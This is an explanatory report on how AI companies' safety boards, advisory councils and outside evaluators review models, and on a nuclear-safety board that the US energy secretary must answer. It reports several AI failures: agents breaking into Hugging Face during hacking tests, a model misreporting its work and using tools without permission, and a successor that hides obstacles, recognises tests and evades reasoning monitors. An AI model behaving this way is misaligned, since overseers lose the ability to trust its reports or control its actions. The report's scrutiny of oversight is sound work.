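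The two boards also overlap. When Not For Private Gain wrote its report, the foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director who has just helped the company plan a launch may find it hard to judge the same launch for the foundation. Not For Private Gain also counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Taylor, whose own company builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.

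In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He has worked on AI at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The appointment seems to meet the attorneys general's demand for a second director who sits only on the foundation's board. It also gives Kolter a colleague with technical knowledge, which may help the committee more than another part-time director from business would.

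### Decisions that never reach the committee

The power to halt a release does little to prevent harm that happens before the release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's account, summarised in Not For Private Gain, staff had faced several important choices earlier. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

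Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. The committee formally has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee must consent to a decision to resume a risky test, or even be told about it.

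The trial also covered an older case. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set strong precedents while the stakes were still low.

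OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded. This may have helped OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit against it, but it doesn't address her point about India. If a partner has its own copy of a model and can launch it without asking, the safety board can advise only after the launch.

Anthropic's comparable bodies have less direct power over a launch. The internal team that reviewed the company's first sabotage report could only advise. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report, as Zvi noted. The Trust also elects members of the company's board. That doesn't by itself let the trustees halt a release, but it might matter a great deal over several years, because the directors can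 replace an executive who keeps ignoring advice.

### The council that opposed adult mode

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI cannot block the company's decisions. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 October 2025, says members will advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally, including while it developed parental controls.

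On the day of that announcement, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would soon get an "adult mode", which would let age-verified adults have erotic conversations. Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch*, which reproduces parts of an Ars Technica report, notes the coincidence. Altman had not told his staff first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The new council could therefore advise on adult mode only after the chief executive had publicly promised it.

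OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal later reported that every member opposed it, and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* gives their number as eight. They warned that AI-written erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", but the company continued working on the plan.

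At one point, the age checks misclassified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so the checks could have classified about 12 million of them as adults.

Altman first said that verified adults would get access to erotica from December 2025, but OpenAI's executives later spoke of the first quarter of 2026, according to Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT's 'Erotic Mode'*. In March, OpenAI postponed the mode again to concentrate on more important work, and by 26 March it had told the Financial Times that the mode was on hold indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), which relays the Financial Times report, attributes the hold to objections from staff and investors and says that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment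 before deciding.

The adult-content mode still had no launch date in early September, and ChatGPT was still refusing requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI has said the mode is still coming.

The council got what it wanted, at least for now, but OpenAI had several other reasons to stop.

| Possible cause of the hold | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
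|---|---|---|
| The council's advice | OpenAI now wants to study emotional attachment, one of the council's two worries | OpenAI kept working on the mode after January, and staff had the same worry |
| Errors in the age checks | About 12 per cent of minors passed as adults | Better checks would fix this without research into attachment |
| Other priorities | OpenAI gave this reason for the earlier delay in March | It doesn't explain the plan for research |
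| Investors | They saw large risks for a small gain | The evidence is a press report about private conversations |

OpenAI may have had enough reason to shelve ChatGPT's adult mode without any advice. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that the company said it was turning towards business customers, the same reason it gave for closing Sora, its video app, less than a week earlier. If that was enough to close a product people were already using, it was probably enough to delay one that nobody had tried yet.

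The council's influence is also hard to separate from that of OpenAI's own employees. Ryan Beiermeister, then vice-president for product policy, spoke out against adult mode. OpenAI later fired her. The company says it did so over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not over her opposition.

OpenAI's next decision may be more informative than the hold. If the company still waits for the research on emotional attachment after the age checks have improved and staff are again free to finish the work, concern about attachment will have affected the product, whether the council or the staff pressed it harder. If it launches without the research, the council's advice probably delayed the launch by a few months at most.

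### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped after internal tests

Adult mode was a side project, but in September 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of its next leading model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 28 September), Zeff (2026) reported that the company made the decision because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing.

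Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. Jain gave similar reasons in a statement quoted in Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*, and said that OpenAI sets an extremely high safety standard for models it releases.

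These findings were much easier to act on than some testers' feeling in 2025 that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, because OpenAI had tests for both faults and could compare the results with the previous model's.

Waiting also hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because customers already had new models. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. After a summer in which its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, OpenAI also had good reason to fear another incident with a model that exceeded its permissions. A company in that position should need less evidence before it delays a release.

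Jain credited internal tests, which company staff run. The case is good evidence that staff can stop a major release, but it gives no particular reason to credit Kolter's committee or an outside reviewer.

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between about two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on the planned date. In the meantime, the company briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

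It is less clear how far OpenAI had repaired the faults. In the new model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 may still be much more honest than the version OpenAI scrapped. If OpenAI published a limit on how often a model may misreport its work, outsiders could check whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed.

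According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Similar scores are therefore less reassuring than they were for GPT-6 Astra, and internal testers may find it harder to argue against the next release.

Anthropic had made a comparable choice in April. According to Veja, the company held back its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding software flaws, then released a derived version under tighter restrictions in June. At both companies, users had to wait and got a somewhat different model.

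### Leaking and resigning

Advisers who fail to persuade an executive can try to reach people with other kinds of power. The public learned from a newspaper that the Expert Council had unanimously opposed adult mode. Without that report, few people would have known about the council's opposition, whether OpenAI launched the feature or shelved it for business reasons.

A leak can also turn a remark that colleagues could have ignored in a meeting into an official question. After the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI employee told Time magazine that the attack felt like a big warning shot from the outside, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. In a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted the remark and asked the company to answer a list of questions by 24 September. He also used the incident to argue for his bill to make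 independent audits mandatory.

But a senator's letter doesn't force a company to reply, and the remark didn't include dates or the number of incidents. Leaks also tend to spread what is quotable, and many more people have probably read the phrase "sexy suicide coach" than the council's reasons for fearing emotional dependence. If OpenAI expects the council's next answer to appear in a newspaper, it may brief the members later or tell them less, which would make their advice worse.

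Resigning is more convincing than writing another memo, which is cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's sense, because someone who gives up a job over a launch is less likely to be exaggerating. A part-time council member, though, gives up much less than an employee does. Resignation also deprives the organisation of a critic who knew its work, and it may replace her with someone more agreeable.

Outsiders also learn little from a departure unless the reason is public. OpenAI's previous head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face, and Not For Private Gain mentions this in its account of the incident. The timing alone is poor evidence of a protest, because people leave jobs for many reasons. Beiermeister's case is harder still to interpret, because she and the company disagree about the allegation behind her dismissal. The three members who left the FDA's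 committee over aducanumab made their objection clear, but the approval stood.

Sometimes a review has its main effect years later, when a court examines what happened. Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024, after the company disbanded her team, according to NeuronFeed. Her account of the Indian deployment became public when she testified in 2026. Former directors and an employee also told the court that they had raised concerns about safety processes as OpenAI restructured, Courthouse News reports. By then GPT-4 had been on the market for three years, so the testimony could affect only decisions about later models.

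## What reviewers of AI companies may see and publish

Campbell knew about the early launch in India because she worked at OpenAI. Outside reviewers know only what a company agrees to show them, and they usually sign a contract that limits what they can say about it. The six most important terms cover which models they can test, which documents they can read, which employees they can question, how much time they have, how freely they can choose the questions, and whether they can publish the answers.

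### OpenAI's contracts in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One excerpt lets testers use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, they disclose nothing confidential, and OpenAI first approves the text in writing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit the company's reasons for refusing approval.

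The contracts define confidential information broadly, to include the testers' own results, the terms of the contract, and the output of any version of a model that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the testers want to publish. Suppose a tester finds in May that an early version of a model deceives its users, and OpenAI releases a later version in June. She still needs permission to publish her result, because the version she tested was never released. If she finds the same fault in the public version in July, another excerpt exempts that result from confidentiality, but that is after the launch. Under these terms, testers can use publicity to put pressure on OpenAI before a launch only if OpenAI agrees to it.

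The excerpt with the exemption also ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows disclosures that a law or a court requires. A company may replace a model within months, so a finding about it could be out of date before the two years end.

OpenAI gave outside testers more access. Some testers of GPT-5 could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. An assessor who has both can check whether a fault found in an early version remains in the final candidate, which Apollo apparently could not do for Claude Opus 4.

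OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline payment. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an assessor who hopes for more work still has a weaker one, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

### How long reviewers get

The outside reviews in 2026 whose length is public ranged from a few days to several months.

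| Review | Reviewers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's Astra before release | Not reported | 4 business days |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI | 3 | 6 days on site |
| METR's test of agent monitoring at Anthropic | 1 | 3 weeks |
| METR and Redwood's test of agent monitoring at OpenAI | 2 | 3 weeks |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Not reported | 6 weeks |
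| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months |

If everyone worked every weekday, the Hugging Face investigators had about 18 person-days on site and Apollo's team will have about 500. But time alone is a poor measure of a review, because one person who spends three weeks attacking a single monitoring system may learn more about it than six people who spend four months waiting for files.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing such visits with continuous assessment because models and safeguards change quickly. A reviewer who stays on can also test whether a repair worked. For now, the paper accepts periodic reviews with a flexible end date, together with extra investigations after serious incidents.

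### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published the Frontier Risk Report, a broader study than its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. The companies also showed METR non-public evidence about how well they could control AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves.

METR asked whether such agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. It grouped its findings by the means, motive and opportunity an agent would have. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary, adds that METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work. Anthropic had relied on only 16 employees in its own risk report, though it asked them a different question.

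METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report itself. METR could therefore publish an unwelcome conclusion even if a company did not allow it to publish the best evidence. Readers would then have to trust METR without seeing that evidence, but this is better than not learning the conclusion at all.

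The study covered the companies' use of agents rather than a particular launch, so no launch date cut the work short. But there was also no single pending decision that the report could change. Taking part together probably also gave the four companies some protection from one another, since none was the only one to have its weaknesses exposed.

### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. OpenAI gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones.

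Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators could read records of the agents' actions, but they could not test whether the same model would do the same thing again when given a slightly different task. This made it harder to establish why the agents had acted as they did.

The records were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, and often left out key details.

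Checking the agents' work solves only part of this problem. Suppose the records contain 50 important episodes, and the AI agents report 45, of which 35 are real. Researchers who check all 45 against the original records can discard the 10 false ones, but this check won't reveal the 15 real episodes that the agents missed. The investigation is therefore better evidence that the episodes it found happened than that there were no others.

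It is hard to say what OpenAI changed because of this review. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, which would have removed several of the investigators' difficulties. But by then the attack itself had alarmed the public and Anthropic had announced a similar programme, so Altman might have made the promise without any investigation.

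A second exercise, which overlapped with the investigation, led to more definite repairs. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, and OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting safeguards in use, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators had not verified the repairs. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during those weeks, so its own engineers might have found some of the same faults, but the evaluators very likely sped up at least some of the repairs.

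OpenAI received a 61-page report on this exercise. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for evading a monitor, but readers of such a summary can't tell how much of the missing detail would have helped an attacker and how much would only have embarrassed the company. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

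### Three dismissals

By mid-November OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Boise State Public Radio identifies one of them, Tomek Korbak, as OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

According to thezvi, they were dismissed ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't say whether this justified the dismissals.

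The researchers have since said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, describes watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI that week over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why anyone needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI's reason concerns how the researchers handled information, while their complaint concerns the company's policy. The researchers could have broken a rule and still been right about the policy.

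Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make it harder for later reviewers to learn anything from OpenAI's staff. An employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over information shared with outsiders will probably check with a manager before telling an assessor anything awkward.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have usually tested models too late. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst accidents could happen then. Outsiders normally receive the final version, but Apollo points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A remote tester who can only send the model questions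 can't examine those procedures.

Reviewers' access affects which formal decisions they could influence. Outsiders who test the final version can advise on whether to release it. Embedded evaluators could also advise on whether to continue a training run, give an agent more permissions or resume a risky test. OpenAI's staff had to decide whether to resume a risky test in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

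In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments, including time for a company to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The same month, the evaluator Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on actual decisions.

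### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' architecture.

Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. This is a large change from METR's two reviews in early 2026, which Anthropic had the right to block entirely.

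Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. METR could push for such terms partly because it had other sources of money. It said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could presumably turn down a bad agreement.

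METR is the only organisation at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | With Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that evaluators can dispute publicly |
| Third | Employee-level | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio is at the first level. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards. A company that gives an evaluator better terms after a first review could use them to reward a mild review, although it may simply want to see first whether the evaluator can keep a secret. Anthropic could reduce this concern by publishing in advance the conditions for moving up a level.

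These levels of access are different from the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed for audits. Assurance is how far outsiders can rely on a conclusion. An evaluator with employee-level access may still provide little assurance if it has only a week to work or asks the wrong question.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The two with the most detailed public terms appear below, beside Anthropic's agreement with METR. Apollo's terms come from its own announcement and later reports that relay or quote it.

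| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Internal systems, but not the models' architecture | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions from during training | A handful, at least one of them internal-only |
| Documents | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except customer data and privileged material | Relevant code, training data and records | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
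| Staff | No separate terms reported | People OpenAI selects, though Apollo may suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Time | Ongoing, according to Anthropic's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned |
| Questions | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

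Apollo Research is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's efforts to align and control them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to its intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looked bad.

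METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's own tests missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can test intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi. A second METR study, of OpenAI's monitors, depended on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

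Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI find faults during training and will report their findings mainly to OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, and engineers may speak more freely to someone who is there to help them. But a company that benefits from helping OpenAI is not well placed to tell the public that OpenAI should stop.

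thezvi also notes that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could find that a monitor works well without learning that a manager had switched it off for an urgent project.

### Talking to employees

Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. This makes it hard for an employee who isn't on the list to raise a complaint about her manager with them in confidence.

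Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks, and it should make Apollo's report more accurate. But OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the most damaging remarks. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. If the report said that OpenAI had declined to confirm five statements about its monitoring, for example, readers would at least know to ask about monitoring.

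Interviews matter because assessors can request a document only if they suspect it exists. At the Post Office, one well-informed employee could have told Second Sight to ask for Deloitte's report.

### Do OpenAI's terms meet the pledge?

Altman promised "employee-like access" without defining it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A company could still refuse a request, but it would have to give the evaluator a specific reason.

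Anthropic's agreement with METR appears to meet this standard, although the description comes from Anthropic and METR did not immediately comment. OpenAI's agreements do not meet it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is good evidence because Transluce knows the terms it signed. It also hopes for broader access next year, so it has little reason to exaggerate its complaints.

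OpenAI says in its defence that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says it is giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the assessors have access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". This may well be more access than most OpenAI employees have, since an accountant there, for example, presumably can't inspect the data from a training run. But the accountant can ask a colleague in another department what went wrong last week, while Apollo's assessors need permission to do that.

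The November terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. Korbak calls the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon quietly. thezvi is a little more hopeful and thinks the pilots could be a reasonable first step if better terms follow. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and, thezvi notes, did not mention Altman's pledge.

Apollo and OpenAI were soon arguing about scope too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called the claim a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). The terms limited Apollo's access to agreed claims, specific models and specific periods. If the two sides had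 not settled which models and periods those were, OpenAI could narrow the review considerably by how it read the terms, without breaking them.

Such a limit would make this kind of review much less useful. Suppose a model's training has ten parts, and an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that one of them rewards subversion. Apollo examines one part, chosen at random, and finds nothing. Even if Apollo never misses a problem in the part it sees, the observer should lower her estimate only to about 47 per cent. Apollo could therefore disprove the claim that training never rewards subversion by finding a problem in that part, but finding none would barely support the claim.

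### The case for limits

AI companies have secrets worth protecting, and some are relevant to safety. Details of how a company trained a model may help an assessor judge whether the model has learned to deceive, but they may also be very valuable to a rival. Reuters reported that the companies worry that evaluators' staff will take what they learn to competitors. An assessor working on site will also come across information unrelated to the assessment.

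Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by supervising assessors, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take off site and making them wait before joining a rival. OpenAI's protocols include such waiting periods. Charnock and colleagues also argue that on-site access can be more secure than remote testing. In the monitoring exercise at OpenAI, someone accompanied the evaluators, who used company devices that never left the premises.

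The worry about security is at least partly justified. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, a small nonprofit that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an attractive target, which is a good reason to keep the most sensitive files on the companies' own machines but a much weaker reason to stop assessors from reading them there.

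Privacy also justifies some limits. Customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations with Claude, and an assessor studying Anthropic's internal agents will rarely need to.

Whether to exclude legally privileged material is harder to judge. Every company needs confidential legal advice, especially after an accident. But an AI company facing lawsuits could put an internal investigation under privilege, as the Post Office did with the follow-up to Swift's review. An agreement could guard against this by guaranteeing reviewers access to logs and test results.

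Companies also want time to repair a fault before the public hears about it. This is reasonable when publication would help an attacker, but without a deadline the company could delay a report by working slowly. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months, in which the evaluator states whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

Several evaluators have accepted redactions in return for the right to describe them. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its pilot. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. These rights are most useful when little is withheld. If Transluce finds serious misbehaviour only in a model that OpenAI uses internally, it can't publish that result, however much it says about the conditions of its work.

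### Who reads the unredacted report

Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee could learn things from an independent report that the company's employees had not told it. Unlike the Post Office and Swift, OpenAI and Transluce agreed before the work began on who would get the full text.

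Transluce is also accepting no payment from OpenAI, apart from computing costs, equipment and a place to work. The arrangement is closer to the reformed audits in Gujarat than to the old ones, but OpenAI must still approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

In their first six weeks, Transluce's staff will judge how good OpenAI's tests are. OpenAI has said it intends to provide information for the follow-up in early 2027 on how test results inform its decisions to release models, though those details were not final in November. If it does, outsiders may be able to compare what the tests found with what executives then decided, without waiting for a court or a newspaper to do so.

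## Laws and agreements that require a review or an answer

The evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic had to negotiate for their access, which the companies could have refused. A law can set some of the terms in advance by requiring an organisation to commission a review, give the reviewers access to its premises and records, answer their advice publicly, or follow it.

Each of these four duties can exist without the others. Suppose a law requires an AI company only to hire an outside evaluator before every launch. The company can give her a reduced version of the model for two days, accept her report and launch whatever she found. If the law also requires the company to give her proper access, she may find the model's faults, but an executive can still ignore her report. A duty to answer requires him to explain in writing why he is launching anyway. Only a duty to follow her advice takes the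 decision away from him, and it effectively makes her a regulator.

Most laws about advice require the recipient to answer it but not to follow it. One of the most detailed versions of this duty applies to the US energy secretary, who has had to answer recommendations from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board for almost four decades.

### The board that the energy secretary has to answer

The Department of Energy runs the sites where the United States makes and dismantles nuclear weapons, and it largely regulates their safety itself. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give the secretary of energy independent advice. The board can't set safety requirements or fine anyone. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), it oversaw more than 150 facilities at ten sites and had about 90 staff, with inspectors living near five of the sites.

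It can, however, start a procedure that the secretary has to finish. The table follows the steps in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023).

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Send a draft recommendation for comment | Board | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Publish the final version and invite public comment | Board | Promptly after the secretary receives it |
| Accept or reject it, in whole or in part, in writing | Secretary | 45 days after publication, or up to 90 if the board agrees |
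| Reaffirm or revise it after a rejection | Board | None |
| Make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to Congress | Secretary | 30 days after hearing from the board |
| Send a plan for the parts the secretary accepts | Secretary | 90 days after publishing the final decision, or 135 with an explanation to Congress |
| Carry out the plan | Secretary | One year, or explain the delay to Congress |

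The secretary may legally reject the same advice twice, but he must do so publicly and give his reasons to the congressional committees that control his budget. If the board believes a threat to public safety is imminent or severe, the decision moves to the President, who must also give Congress his reasons. The law makes an exception for classified information, which is important at a weapons plant.

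The board can also require reports from the secretary, and it has used this power to follow up on at least one rejected recommendation. The department turned down the board's 2019 recommendation about buildings at the Savannah River Site that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In 2023 the board required it to report every year on its progress in upgrading safety systems there, which would protect nearby workers if, for instance, an earthquake started a fire. This recommendation would count as a failure in a tally of accepted recommendations, although the department was apparently making some improvements, which it might have made anyway.

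Accepted advice can also have little effect. The Department of Energy (2021) sent Congress its final decision on another recommendation, about nuclear safety rules, and explained its reasons, as the law requires. Nearly five years later, the board was still waiting for work that the department had promised in its plan.

### How the department narrowed access, and Congress widened it

For years, staff dealt with the board under a departmental manual, the first version of which the department wrote with the board's help in 1996. In May 2018 the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, which it wrote without the board. The department said the manual was out of date and blurred the difference between the department, which owns and regulates the sites, and an outside adviser. This explanation had some merit, because the manual allowed the board to accept or reject the department's plans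 for carrying out recommendations, a power the statute doesn't give it.

But the order went much further than correcting that. According to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, it excluded the department's employees and contractors from the board's safety recommendations, put some facilities off limits, and let staff talk to the board only after headquarters had told them what to say. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2018), whose oversight the order restricted, estimated in slides that it could limit that oversight to 29 per cent of the facilities. The energy secretary replied that the order did not hinder cooperation. GAO later agreed with the board that the order restricted access in ways the statute did not.

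In December 2019, Congress changed the statute to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" instead of "ready access", whatever hazard category the department gave a facility. The secretary may refuse access only to people who lack the right security clearance or don't need the access for their duties. Every six months, the board must tell Congress which written requests the secretary has denied. The department issued a revised order in 2020, and the two agencies signed an agreement in 2022 on how access would work.

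### The board in 2026

In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that it had no denials of access to report for the previous six months. A year later the Board (2026) reported eight explicit denials and a longer list of requests that the department had left unanswered. It called its difficulties with access "the most significant in its history".

Some of the denials followed a memorandum of 10 March 2026, in which two senior officials told the department's field offices not to give the board drafts of safety standards. If staff thought a request might exceed the board's authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. The officials argued that the board only advises, that the secretary must keep all authority to decide, and that he and the President need to deliberate in private.

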